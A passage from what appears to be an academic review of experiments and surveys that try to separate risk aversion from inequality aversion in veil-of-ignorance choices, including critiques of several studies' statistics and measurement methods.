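Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, found the opposite with 192 students at a German university. Each group had three members and an outsider. The members started each round with amounts such as 0, 20 and 100 units, and didn't know which was theirs. Each of the four people proposed a way to divide another 180 units among the three starting positions. In this example, adding 100, 80 and 0 leaves every member with 100. The outsider's payment was fixed.

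Members proposed fully equal results in 57% of their decisions, and detached outsiders did so in 68% of theirs. This is surprising because a member could expect 100 units on average under any proposal, so even slight risk aversion gave her a selfish reason to equalize, on top of any moral one. Aguiar and colleagues attribute the gap partly to members who liked risk, since self-described risk-takers proposed less equal results. Some people become more cautious when they have a stake and others become more willing to gamble, so removing the stake can make the average proposal more or less equal.

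They also concluded that attitudes to risk did not affect the outsiders' proposals, but the evidence is weak. The estimated link between risk-taking and unequal proposals was 0.169 for members and 0.114 for detached outsiders. With only 42 detached outsiders, the standard error on their estimate was 0.174, so the true link could be zero or as strong as for members.

A second set of outsiders also received a fixed payment for the task, but each had been given one of the three starting amounts and knew which. They equalized in only 54% of decisions. When they proposed unequal results, they favored members who had started where they had. Outsiders with the lowest starting amount gave the lowest position about 20 units more than detached outsiders did. They had nothing to gain from favoring anyone, so removing a person's stake doesn't guarantee impartiality.

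The effect of having a personal stake also depends on whether people know the odds. Traub, Seidl and colleagues (2003), in *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding*, had the same people judge income distributions both as future members and as uninvolved umpires. On average, participants were less averse to inequality as umpires than as future members when they didn't know the odds of landing in each position, and more averse when they did. In both cases, about half of them moved in the same direction as the average, a quarter moved the other way and a quarter did not change.

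According to Aguiar and colleagues, the umpires' moderate aversion to inequality did not depend on what they knew about the odds. If so, mainly the future members reacted to the odds, and unknown odds seem to have frightened them. People know the odds behind Harsanyi's veil but not behind Rawls's, so comparing them with planners could suggest that self-interest makes them too egalitarian behind Rawls's veil and not egalitarian enough behind Harsanyi's.

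### The effect of wording

A few words in the instructions can affect people's choices as much as the stake does. Traub, Seidl and Schmidt asked 252 students in Hannover to rank 12 lists of five amounts (*An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, 2008). They divided the students into four groups and later paid a few of them according to the rankings, with up to 125 euros at stake. Seven of the lists had the same average, so a cautious gambler would rank them from least to most spread out. The table shows how closely each group's ranking matched the cautious gambler's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

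| What the students were choosing | Match with a cautious gambler |
|---|---|
| Their own prize in a lottery | 0.96 |
| Their own payoff, with the lists described as income distributions | 0.79 |
| Payoffs for five other people | 0.59 |
| Payoffs for themselves and four others, from behind a veil | −0.02 |

The first two groups faced the same gamble. But the students who read that the lists were income distributions ranked all 12 much more like the planners (a correlation of 0.94) than like the lottery group (0.65). They seem to have answered as citizens, although only their own money was at stake. The lottery group took part a year later than the others, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who uses a matched lottery. If the lottery instructions mention prizes and the veil instructions mention incomes, a researcher who subtracts one result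 from the other will count the effect of the wording as concern for the stranger.

The students behind the veil matched so badly mainly because they disliked the perfectly equal list, which would have paid everyone 30 euros. Caution can't explain this, since that list was also the safest. They also gave a low rank to the only list that included a zero. Traub and colleagues suggest that these students wanted a distribution equal enough to be acceptable but with some chance of getting more than the others. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, but it does show that people behind a veil can have social motives that make them choose less equality.

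### What planners will pay for equality

In *Individual social welfare preferences* (Hong, Ding and Yao, 2015), each participant acted as a planner and set the incomes of two other people 20 times. Each extra unit for the poorer person reduced the richer person's income by between 1 and 10 units, depending on the round. Heufer and colleagues report that about 60% of the planners leaned towards efficiency, meaning a larger total income.

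The 60% of planners who lean towards efficiency may still give up a lot to help the poorer person. A planner belongs to this group if she spends a smaller share of the budget on the poorer person when equality becomes more expensive, which corresponds to an inequality-aversion coefficient below 1 in Atkinson's formula. Suppose a planner with a coefficient of 0.9 has 100 units to spend, and each unit for the poorer person costs 4. She gives the poorer person about 12 units and the richer one about 54, so the total is about a third less than the 100 she could have given the richer person alone. Only a little over half of the planners made choices that fit a single consistent ranking, so the estimates are more reliable for some than for others.

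Planners who choose unequal results may think fairness means something other than equality. *Spectators versus stakeholders with or without veil of ignorance* describes a randomized experiment in which people chose the rule for dividing money. Spectators tended to guarantee everyone an equal minimum and then reward talent. People behind a veil of ignorance did this less often, and most of those who knew their position chose whichever rule paid them the most. A researcher who measured only inequality aversion would miss the spectators' desire to reward talent.

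### Caution on other people's behalf

Even when the chooser faces no risk, the people she chooses for may. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, chance decided which of two strangers got the larger income. Each stranger therefore faced a gamble, and a planner could choose equality to protect them from it. Her choice would then reflect both caution and dislike of the income gap, as a choice behind the veil does, but the caution would concern the strangers' risk instead of her own. Buchak's argument about the painful shoulder would justify such caution.

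Researchers know little about how strong this caution is. In the experiments on shared gambles that Heufer and colleagues cite, the choosers also had their own money in the gamble, so the results don't show what people do when only someone else's money is at risk. In an experiment on health, students with no stake were averse to risks of health losses for others, and this aversion was unrelated to how much they disliked unequal chances.

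An experiment in Rotterdam tried to separate these concerns. Each of 55 students acted as a planner for ten others and made 30 choices between ways of allocating money, for a fixed payment of 7.50 euros. In one version, the options were:

| Allocation | Same chances for all? | Same result for all? | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 7.50 | Yes | Yes | 75 |
| One coin flip gives everyone 10 or everyone 5 | Yes | Yes | 100 or 50 |
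| Ten separate coin flips for 10 or 5 | Yes | Almost never | 50 to 100 |
| A random draw gives five people 10 and five people 5 | Yes | No | 75 |
| Student numbers decide who gets 10 and who gets 5 | No | No | 75 |

The last two rows give the clearest result. Both always leave five people with 10 and five with 5, but most planners preferred the random draw to the student-number rule. This is good evidence that they cared about *ex ante* fairness, the concern behind Diamond's coin flip. The rule favored people whose student numbers had a low digit sum. The planners had no obvious way to know who those people were, but they still seem to have objected to using a fixed criterion.

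The planners' other preferences are harder to explain. Most of them preferred ten separate flips to one shared flip, and the shared flip to the random draw. If they had mainly disliked unequal results, they should have preferred the shared flip to separate ones. If they had mainly disliked risk to the group's total, they should have preferred the random draw, which always pays out 75 euros. They also showed no clear preference between ten separate flips and a sure 7.50 euros for everyone, which suggests that they weren't very cautious on others' behalf when the worst result was 5 euros.

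When the experimenters estimated all the concerns together, the average planner seemed to dislike unequal chances and individual risk but to like unequal results and risk to the total. When they left out the other concerns, the same data showed a dislike of unequal results. Because the estimate changes sign, it is a poor basis for saying that people enjoy inequality. In these allocations, reducing the inequality of results usually makes the total riskier, so the data can't easily separate the two. The planners may also have liked separate flips because chance, rather than the planner, was then responsible for who did badly.

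In *Decomposing social risk preferences for health and wealth*, Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen measured attitudes to the same four things in a large, representative sample: individual risk, risk to the group, unequal chances and unequal results. When the outcomes were gains, people were on average averse to both risk and inequality, for health as well as wealth. This makes a general preference for unequal results look less likely.

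Individual answers are less dependable than averages. In *On the Stability of Social Risk Preferences for Health and Wealth* (Attema, L'haridon and van de Kuilen, 2026), the largest group had utilitarian preferences, followed by people who judged results and then by people who judged chances. But a person's answers were only modestly correlated between waves, so a researcher who wants to know which group a particular person belongs to should ask more than once.

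### Shared losses and unequal losses

Abásolo and Tsuchiya (2019), in *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income*, held each individual's risk constant across two questions. They interviewed people in and around Madrid and Barcelona about an imaginary community of 1,000, in which everyone would lose two weeks of income. In one question, the alternative was that 500 people, picked at random, would lose four weeks and the rest would lose nothing. In the other, the alternative was an even chance that all 1,000 would lose four weeks and an even chance that nobody would. Other versions used losses of three, five or six weeks, or weeks of serious illness instead of lost income.

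Both alternatives give each person an even chance of the same loss. Caution on behalf of individuals should therefore make both equally unattractive, and any difference between the answers must come from something else, such as a dislike of unequal results or a fear that everyone will suffer at once. (What Abásolo and Tsuchiya call aversion to unequal outcomes can still include caution for individuals. Only the comparison removes it.)

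Respondents were more averse to the unequal loss than to the shared risk when the loss was of income, but the reverse was true for health. This makes it hard to measure a person's concern for equality once and apply it everywhere. Someone who would spread a loss of income evenly may still prefer a treatment that is certain to protect half the population to one that might protect everybody or nobody.

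### Giving someone a chance

In some experiments, choosers can give up their own money to benefit another person, and only the other person faces any risk. Suppose a woman has 10 dollars and can give some to a stranger. In one version, the stranger gets the money she gives up. In another, each dollar she gives up buys the stranger a 10% chance of winning 10 dollars, which is worth a dollar on average. If she cares only about average payoffs, she gives the same amount in both versions.

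If she compares results, the chance is a worse gift than the money, because the stranger will probably get nothing and, if he wins, will have more than she does. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, someone with an α of 1 and a β of 0.6 would give away half the money in the first version but spend only about 6% of it on chances in the second. Any values of α and β that Fehr and Schmidt allow would reduce her giving by at least half.

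The economists Michelle Brock, Andreas Lange and Erkut Ozbay published results from dictator games of this kind in 2013. Average giving fell from 21% to 15% when the recipient got a lottery instead of money. Giving did drop, but by less than a third, so neither version of the formula fits well on its own. Some dictators may have cared about both chances and results, as Saito's model allows. Others may have thought that a cautious recipient would get less out of a lottery. Heufer and colleagues read experiments like this one as evidence that people care about *ex ante* fairness.

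### Questions without a lottery

An experimenter can remove everyone's risk by telling the planner exactly who is rich and who is poor. Atkinson's leaky bucket does this, with a transfer from rich to poor that loses some of the money along the way. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (Fleurbaey and Zambrano, 2025) cites two surveys that use this kind of trade-off. The average inequality-aversion coefficient was 2.9 among students and 3.27 in a representative sample from Ontario. With a coefficient of 3, it is worth taking 8 dollars from one person to give 1 dollar to someone with half the income.

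Most of the planners in Hong and colleagues' experiment had coefficients below 1. The people and the stakes were different, but the way a question presents the trade-off may also matter. Fleurbaey and Zambrano point out that a coefficient of 2 sounds extreme when described as a leaky bucket, because it lets 75 cents of a small one-dollar transfer leak away when one person has twice as much as the other. Suppose the question is instead whether someone with 20,000 may lose 10% so that someone with 10,000 can gain 10%. Many people would find this reasonable, though the richer person loses 2,000 and the poorer one gains only 1,000. Yet anyone who approves transfers of every size at this two-for-one rate, up to the one that leaves both people with 13,333, needs a coefficient of at least 2.

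In their own question, Ann and Bob start with equal incomes of 20,000. Bob could become enormously rich if Ann gave up some of her income, and they ask how much she may lose. They call the amount she must keep, however rich Bob becomes, her *protected income*.

With a coefficient of 2, the value of an income c is −1/c, so Ann's and Bob's incomes have a total value of −2/20,000, or −1/10,000. As Bob gets richer, the value of his income rises towards zero but never reaches it. Ann's income must therefore stay above 10,000, because at that level its value alone is −1/10,000. For any coefficient η (eta) above 1, the protected share of her income is 2^(1/(1−η)). With a coefficient of 1 or less, nothing is protected. For example, with a coefficient of 0.5, leaving Ann with nothing is acceptable once Bob has 80,000.

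| Coefficient | Dollars worth taking from someone twice as rich to give 1 dollar | Share that leaks away | Share of Ann's income that is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 29% | None |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | None |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 88% | 71% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% | 84% |

Someone who would let at most half of a small transfer leak away has a coefficient of 1. If the same person also insists that Ann keep at least half her income, the coefficient has to be 2. Fleurbaey and Zambrano think their question pushes people towards higher values. This seems plausible, but they do not test it.

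Even when a question involves no lottery, the answer may not measure inequality aversion. A person may refuse to take someone's money because it belongs to them, or reject a transfer that loses money along the way because they dislike waste. Some people's answers may not fit any coefficient of inequality aversion. Traub and colleagues note that in earlier studies, only 30% to 60% of responses supported basic principles of inequality measurement, including the principle that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality.

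### When the chooser has nothing to lose

A planner loses nothing by choosing equality, so she can choose it without caring much about it, or leave things as they are to save effort. In one experiment, spectators could redistribute money between two people or leave it alone. When the researchers made leaving it alone more salient, without changing the possible redistributions, the share who did so rose from 12.3% to 38%, a larger shift than one would expect if spectators had firm views about the right division.

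Larger stakes for the recipients would make the choice more serious, but few researchers can pay for them. Abásolo and Tsuchiya note that experiments with real money involve modest sums and tend to bring out personal preferences, while surveys can ask about large incomes or deaths but have no real consequences. A planner who accepts one student getting 10 euros and another 5 may object strongly to the same ratio in wages.

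Durante, Putterman and van der Weele (2013), in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness*, studied choices about redistribution both by planners, who were unaffected by it, and by people who had a stake. They also varied whether the chooser knew her own income before tax, what the tax would cost her, how much of the money would be lost, and whether people had earned their unequal incomes. This let them estimate separate weights for self-interest, insurance and concern about others.

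Such estimates are useful for interpreting choices behind the veil only if people apply the same principles when their own money is at stake. A laboratory experiment with three-person dictator games provides some evidence that they do, at least partly. People who sacrificed more of the total for equality between two others also tended to sacrifice more of it for equality when dividing money between themselves and someone else.

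## Surveys about risk and inequality in imagined societies

Researchers have more control in surveys about imagined societies than with a real pot of money. They can fix one person's income while changing everyone else's, or change that person's risk without changing anything for everyone else.

In the earliest of these surveys, researchers treated choices behind a veil of ignorance as a measure of risk aversion. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, asked people to choose between hypothetical societies for an imagined grandchild. Most people care how a grandchild would fare, but they can't use the choice to favour their own salary. Carlsson, Gupta and Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance in India*, also used a veil, this time to measure students' aversion to social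 inequality. They reported the result as a coefficient of relative risk aversion, with a median of about 3 regardless of caste.

If some of the students were like Tom, though, the 3 partly measures their dislike of inequality, and their risk aversion is lower than 3.

### Two questions about one grandchild

Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*, asked about risk and inequality separately. They surveyed 324 Swedish students, again about an imagined grandchild. In the first part, the students chose between lotteries for the grandchild's income. The society stayed the same, and one person's lottery makes no noticeable difference to its inequality. In the second part, the students chose between societies with different average incomes and levels of inequality. The grandchild would earn exactly the average in whichever society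 they picked, so the choice carried no risk.

Ines would pick the safer lottery in the first part and the richer society in the second. Tom would pick the lottery with the higher average, then give up some of his grandchild's income for a more equal society. Each part varies only one thing, so nobody has to subtract one answer from the other to separate risk aversion from concern for fairness.

The second part needs a measure of inequality. Carlsson and colleagues used the *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation of incomes divided by their average. For a grandchild who earns the average income x, the value of a society with a coefficient of variation Φ (phi) is

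x(1 − βΦ)

Here β measures the dislike of inequality anywhere in the society, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's β concerned only gaps in a person's own favor. Suppose a student is indifferent between a society where the grandchild earns 24,000 and Φ is 0.3 and one where the grandchild earns 20,000 and Φ is 0.2. Then

24,000(1 − 0.3β) = 20,000(1 − 0.2β)

so 4,000 = 3,200β, and β is 1.25. Both societies are then worth 15,000. A student who prefers the more equal society has a β above 1.25, and one who prefers the richer society has a β below it. Further pairs narrow the range.

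Because the grandchild earns the average, xΦ is the standard deviation, so the formula is income minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Frignani and Ponti fitted the same formula to gambles. Here β measures attitudes to inequality only because students are told that the grandchild will earn the average for certain, so the result depends on students believing this.

The students' median coefficient of relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. Most were also willing to pay for equality when the grandchild faced no risk, which is fairly good evidence that many people's choices behind a veil of ignorance reflect something besides risk aversion. Women and left-wing voters were more averse to both risk and inequality than other students.

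It is less clear that the first part measured only risk aversion. Johansson-Stenman and colleagues had found that people care strongly about relative income. When the rest of society stays the same, a grandchild who draws a low income is both poor and behind everyone else. A student who minds the grandchild being behind will choose a safer lottery and look more risk-averse than she is.

The grandchild causes another problem, because the researchers want to know the student's own attitude to risk and she may be guessing at someone else's. In one experiment in Daruvala's (2006) thesis, *Experimental Studies on Risk, Inequality and Relative Standing*, people made risky choices for others. They generally combined their own preferences with predictions of what the others would want, and those predictions relied partly on stereotypes, such as the belief that women are more cautious. The student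 may also feel that she should be more careful with a grandchild's income than with her own.

Paying for equality isn't always a sign of fairness concern, either. A student may expect an unequal society to have more crime or worse schools and want to spare her grandchild both. She would then be paying to improve one person's life, as Ines might. The second part removes the grandchild's income risk, but inequality might still affect the grandchild in other ways.

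### When extra income makes society worse off

It matters a great deal which motive the answers express. Suppose everyone in the richer society has a β of 1.25, and we add up what the society is worth to each of its n members. The total is n times the average income minus 1.25 times n times the standard deviation. An extra dollar for a person with income xᵢ changes this total by

1 − 1.25(xᵢ − average)/(standard deviation)

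The person gains a dollar, but if she earns more than average, her gain also increases the inequality that everybody dislikes. With an average of 24,000 and a standard deviation of 7,200, the extra dollar lowers the total whenever she earns more than 29,760. On this calculation, society would be better off if someone earning 30,000 threw a dollar away.

Carlsson and colleagues point out that welfare can fall in this way at high incomes, and Johansson-Stenman and colleagues found that it can happen at incomes far from extreme. This could never happen if people's choices reflected only risk aversion, because an extra dollar would always add at least a little to welfare, even for a rich person. A government that mistook one motive for the other could therefore be wrong about whether a policy raises or lowers welfare.

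### Luck, effort and the grandchild's place

Willingness to pay for equality doesn't show what people find wrong with inequality. Bergolo, Burdin and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Dissecting Inequality-Averse Preferences* with more than 1,800 first-year economics and business students in Uruguay. Each student chose a society for a grandchild living 60 years from now. A ten-floor building represented each society, and coins on each floor showed how much that tenth of the population earned. The instructions stated that everyone could meet their basic needs, so that students wouldn't choose equality just to prevent poverty.

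In one set of choices, society A had an average income of 30,000 and a coefficient of variation of 0.385. Nine alternatives had half as much inequality but offered the grandchild different incomes. A student who accepted 28,950 in the more equal society but refused the next lower offer had an inequality-aversion parameter between 0.05 and 0.09. A student who picked A even when the more equal society offered a higher income was giving up income for greater inequality.

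Among students who received no further information, the average parameter was 0.214, meaning they would give up about 2% of the grandchild's income to reduce inequality by 10%, or about 14% to halve it. This number isn't directly comparable with the β of 1.25 because Bergolo and colleagues used a different formula, in which the parameter is an elasticity. On their scale, the indifferent student in the Swedish example would score ln(1.2)/ln(1.5), or 0.45.

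Before choosing, other students also read either that people's incomes, including the grandchild's, reflected lifelong effort or that they were a matter of luck. Students were much less willing to accept inequality that came from luck, whether the grandchild was at the bottom, in the middle or at the top. The grandchild's income was certain in all these cases, so risk aversion can't explain the difference. This is some of the best evidence in these surveys for a moral motive. It also suggests that a single parameter for inequality aversion is a poor summary of that motive, since how much students objected to the same gap depended on its source.

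Students paid a larger share of income for equality when the grandchild was rich than when the grandchild was poor. This counts against envy as the main motive, since envy would make equality most valuable to the poorest person. Bergolo and colleagues suggest instead that people buy more equality when they can afford it.

A fourth group learned that the grandchild might move up or down. This made students less averse to inequality when the grandchild started at the bottom and more averse when the grandchild started at the top. The students seem to have been thinking about the grandchild's prospects, since a poor grandchild could rise to a high income and a rich one could lose theirs. The result also supports the original design, because telling students about this mobility should have made little difference if they had ignored the instructions and assumed it all along.

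Costa-Font and Cowell (2024), in *Specific Egalitarianism*, deliberately left the grandchild's place unknown. They used representative surveys in England to compare these imaginary-grandchild lotteries with direct questions about trading a higher level of income or health for less inequality in it. The lotteries gave higher estimates of inequality aversion, as we would expect if people were adding caution about the grandchild to a dislike of inequality. Costa-Font and Cowell also found that risk aversion was one of the main influences on the estimates. But the two methods also differ in wording and difficulty, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of the contribution of risk.

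Average estimates ranged from about 0.8 to 1.5 across income and health, which means giving up 8% to 15% to reduce inequality by 10%. Students in Uruguay would give up only 2%. The samples and questions are too different to say how much of the difference comes from hiding the grandchild's place.

### Gambling with life satisfaction

In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues left income out of their survey. They asked 300 people in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and party, about five imaginary lives. In the best, a person loves their job, sees family and friends constantly and plays sport almost every day. In the worst, a person is physically unable to work or visit anyone and always feels lonely. The median respondent rated the five lives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on a ten-point scale of life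 satisfaction.

The respondents then made *standard gambles*, in which a person chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that could turn out better or worse. In the personal version, they made a medical decision, such as whether to have the middle life for certain or take a treatment that might lead to the life above it or the one below. In the societal version, they were policymakers choosing between a policy that gave everybody the middle life and one that gave some people the better life and the rest the worse one.

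The first gamble had a 1-in-2 chance of the worse life. Anyone who refused it saw the same gamble with a chance of 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to one in a million. If p is the highest risk a person will accept, the loss matters to her

λ = (1 − p)/p

times as much as the gain. A λ (lambda) of 1 means she is neutral to risk, and a higher value means she is more cautious. Cooper and colleagues knew only which risks a person had refused and accepted, so they took a midpoint between the two on a logarithmic scale. This produces a small number of widely spaced scores:

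| Refused | Accepted | Score | Values of λ that would get this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 2 | 0.4 | Below 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 2.2 | 1 to 4 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 6.1 | 4 to 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 30.6 | 9 to 99 |

When death was not a possible outcome, the median score was 2.2 for personal risk and 4.0 for societal inequality. These scores mean that the median respondent would accept about a 31% risk of the worse life for herself but would let only about 20% of the population live it. When the worse outcome was death, the median societal score rose to 30.6, while the median personal score stayed at 2.2.

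Inequality aversion was almost unrelated to left-right views among these respondents, unlike among the Swedish students. The correlation was −0.05, and with about 270 people, any true correlation is probably weaker than 0.2. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about well-being don't trigger party loyalties the way questions about money do.

Cooper and colleagues also worked out what the scores imply for the UK, where average life satisfaction was 7.45. The actual distribution is as good as one in which everyone is at 6.80 if judged by the median respondent's attitude to personal risk, or at 5.69 if judged by the median attitude to societal inequality. A government that used the second figure would give up 1.76 points of average satisfaction for complete equality, although respondents would have given up 0.65 of those points just to avoid personal risk. These estimates are sensitive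 to how people treat tiny probabilities, which they tend to overweight. When Cooper and colleagues applied a typical correction for this, the largest reduction fell from 1.76 points to 0.74.

### What the societal question added

The gap between 2.2 and 4.0 is harder to interpret because the societal question included the respondent's own risk. Cooper and colleagues reminded the policymakers that "the policy will affect you as well" and that they didn't yet know how. The societal version is therefore a choice behind a veil of ignorance, and the personal version is something like its matched lottery. The societal score of 4.0 measures caution and concern for others together, and only the difference between the two scores can be due to other people.

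That difference may include more than inequality aversion. Some respondents said they found it hard to decide for others, and they may have been careful for the reason Buchak gives in her painful shoulder example. In the gambles with death, a policymaker also knows that some people will die because of the policy. In a country of 70 million, even a one-in-a-million risk means about 70 deaths. A person can refuse to cause those deaths without having any view about equality.

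Question order is another possible explanation. Everyone answered the personal gambles first, because people in the pilot had found them easier. Respondents may have grown tired or more cautious as they went on, which could have changed their later answers. Cooper and colleagues could have checked this by giving half the sample the societal gambles first. The settings of the two versions, one medical and one political, may also matter, since students in Traub and colleagues' study ranked the same gamble differently when its description changed.

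Cooper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the two scores and concluded that people who take more risks themselves are also more willing to take risks for others. But a correlation of this size doesn't show that caution and fairness concern go together. If each person's societal score were the sum of her caution and an unrelated concern for others, and both varied equally from person to person, the correlation between caution and the societal score would be about 0.71, because the societal score includes caution. The survey is therefore compatible with Heufer and colleagues' finding that the two motives are unrelated.

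Cooper and colleagues write that 73% of respondents were *more* averse to societal inequality than to personal risk, but according to the heading in their results table, 73% is the share whose societal score was greater than *or equal to* their personal score. If the heading is right, the 73% includes everyone whose two scores were equal, and Cooper and colleagues don't report how many there were.

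Many respondents could be tied, since anyone with a λ between 1 and 4 gets the same value, 2.2. For the three individual gambles without death, the share was between 79% and 81%. It fell to 73% when Cooper and colleagues averaged each person's scores over those gambles, which makes exact ties rarer. We would expect this drop if ties had inflated the figures. Ties are a worse problem here than ordinary rounding error because, as Cooper and colleagues explain, a person who thinks only about her own risk behind the veil should have equal scores. The tied respondents fit that prediction exactly, but they are included in the 73% as evidence against it.

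The coarse scale can also exaggerate differences. Someone with a λ of 3.9 for herself and 4.1 for society would score 2.2 and 6.1. Still, the medians differ, and the top quarter of scores was above 4.0 for personal risk and above 13.7 for societal inequality. Many people were more careful when the choice affected everybody, but we can't tell from the survey how much of this was due to concern for fairness.

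Cooper and colleagues doubt that telling policymakers they would be unaffected would change the answers much, since 73% of people were more sensitive to inequality than to personal risk. But the inequality score included the respondent's own risk, and their argument assumes that this risk had little effect on it. A third set of gambles, in which the policymaker lives elsewhere, would settle the matter.

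### Satisfaction in unequal regions

*Distaste for inequality* (Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Ramos, 2019) uses a long-running German household survey instead of imaginary choices. Between 2004 and 2013, about 25,000 people rated their life satisfaction and their willingness to take risks, each from 0 to 10. The paper compares each person's satisfaction over time with income inequality in their region, allowing for changes in income, employment and other circumstances.

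People were less satisfied when their region was more unequal. A 10% fall in the Gini index was associated with the same gain in satisfaction as a 5.8% rise in household income, or about 165 euros a month. Respondents didn't have to give a view on inequality, so they couldn't exaggerate their dislike of it to make a good impression.

Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Ramos also concluded that risk-averse people dislike inequality more. They divided the sample into risk-takers, who had rated their willingness to take risks at 9 or 10, and everyone else. The estimated effect of the Gini index on satisfaction was 0.919 for risk-takers and −0.558 for the rest, a difference they report as highly significant (p < 0.000).

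Their standard errors are too large to support this. Only 2.6% of the sample counted as risk-takers, so the standard error on the first estimate is 2.242. The gap between the groups is 1.48, with a standard error of about 2.25, so a gap at least this large would appear about half the time even if risk attitudes made no difference. The same problem affects their comparison of women and men. The panel provides good evidence that inequality and dissatisfaction are associated in Germany, but almost no evidence about whether caution is the reason.

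Even a clearer result would have been hard to interpret. If cautious people were unhappier in unequal regions, the likely reason would be the one Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Ramos start from, that people see from a wide range of incomes how far they could fall. Ines has this worry, and it can make someone miserable even if she doesn't think the distribution is unfair. Tom might think it very unfair and still report being as satisfied as before.

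### How far to trust imaginary choices

*Hypothetical bias* is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the consequences are real. In the grandchild surveys, giving up 14% of an income costs the student nothing, so a student can do it to feel generous or to please the researchers. Epper and Mitrouchev note that real stakes help with both this bias and inattention, but are expensive to provide in large surveys. For some questions, such as those about life satisfaction, researchers can't provide the outcome as a real payment.

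Bergolo and colleagues ran their survey anonymously online and got much the same answers when they repeated it in a classroom. Students who gave up more imaginary money for equality also tended to support redistribution when asked directly, so they weren't answering at random. Neither check shows that the students would give up real money. Bergolo and colleagues say researchers disagree about whether imaginary choices make people look more generous than they are.

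The bias distorts some results less than others. If every student in Uruguay exaggerated by the same amount, the 2% would be too high, but the difference between the luck and effort groups would still be correct. Most students saw only one of the messages, so they couldn't easily work out what the researchers were comparing.

Subtracting a private gamble from a societal choice offers no such protection. A person has little reason to try to look good when deciding about her own medical treatment, but plenty when deciding as a policymaker how many people will suffer. If she exaggerates only as a policymaker, the subtraction doesn't remove the exaggeration, and the researcher records it as concern for others. This could explain part of the gap between 2.2 and 4.0. It could also help explain why most survey respondents favor equality, while in Hörisch's paid experiment only women showed an added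 concern for it behind the veil. But Hörisch's participants were dividing 12 euros, and people may care more about inequality between lives than between small prizes.

Imaginary choices may also be better than real ones for learning people's principles. Bergolo and colleagues cite Wulf Gaertner and Erik Schokkaert's view that questionnaires suit research on what people consider a just distribution. Someone who says in a survey that a society should not leave anyone destitute, but keeps the money when the choice is real, may sincerely hold the principle and fail to live up to it. In that case, her survey answer is better evidence of the principle than her behavior is.

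That defense doesn't extend to risk aversion. Risk aversion concerns how someone behaves, and she may predict her behavior badly if she has never faced such a gamble. A survey can therefore measure her views on justice reasonably well but her risk aversion poorly, which would lead a researcher who needs both to misinterpret her choice behind the veil.

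## How errors in measuring risk attitudes mislead

Many studies have no matched lottery to subtract, so researchers measure each person's attitude to risk separately, with a short task or a survey question, and control for it in a regression. In effect, they compare people with the same risk score to see whether those with a higher fairness score choose equality more often. If they do, the researchers conclude that fairness matters in addition to caution. This reasoning works only if people with the same risk score are equally cautious.

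### Three ways to measure caution

The best-known task is a list of ten choices from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). In every row, option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, both options have a one-in-ten chance of paying the higher amount, so A pays $1.17 more on average. That chance rises by a tenth with each row, until the last row offers a sure $2.00 or a sure $3.85. A risk-neutral person picks A four times and then switches to B, while a risk-averse person switches later. Researchers count the safe choices and, assuming constant relative risk aversion, convert the count into a range for the risk-aversion coefficient.

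| Safe choices | Coefficient | Small real payoffs | Imaginary payoffs 20 times as large | Real payoffs 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Below −0.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 or more | Above 0.68 | 17% | 15% | 39% |

Multiplying the payoffs by 20 made people much more cautious when the payoffs were real, but not when they were imaginary. If the coefficient were constant, the larger payoffs would not have changed people's choices in either case. People apparently don't foresee how cautious a large real gamble would make them, which is a problem for surveys that measure risk aversion with imaginary incomes.

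A second method is a *budget line*, like the menus Heufer and colleagues used in Xiamen, where a person can raise the bad outcome by giving up some of the good one at a set rate. Suppose the odds are even and she must give up two units of the good outcome for each unit she adds to the bad one. If her coefficient is 1, she makes the good outcome twice as large as the bad one. With a coefficient of 0.5 she makes it four times as large, and with a coefficient of 2, about 1.4 times. Repeating the task at many rates gives a finer estimate than Holt and Laury's list and shows whether her choices are consistent, but it takes much longer.

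The third method is a single survey question. *Individual risk attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2009) studied one from the German household survey that Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Ramos also used, in which people rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. (DeepMind's veil experiments also relied on a survey measure.) The question mentions no stakes or odds, so two equally cautious people may give different answers because they have different risks in mind. When Dohmen and colleagues put the same question to another 450 people and offered them paid lotteries, the answers predicted the lottery choices.

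In an earlier version of the paper, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2005) reported that the general question predicted all the risky behaviors they studied, while a standard lottery measure did not. But the best predictor of each behavior was usually a question about risk in that area of life. The general question may therefore be the wrong control for a choice about incomes.

### How well the measures agree

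These methods don't all seem to measure the same trait well, so it matters which one a researcher uses. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students in Innsbruck four common tasks, including Holt and Laury's list. The correlations between tasks ranged from 0.22 to 0.37. Each student's choice in a task implied a range for the coefficient of risk aversion. On average, these ranges overlapped in only 2.8 of the 6 possible pairs of tasks, compared with 1.3 if students had chosen at random.

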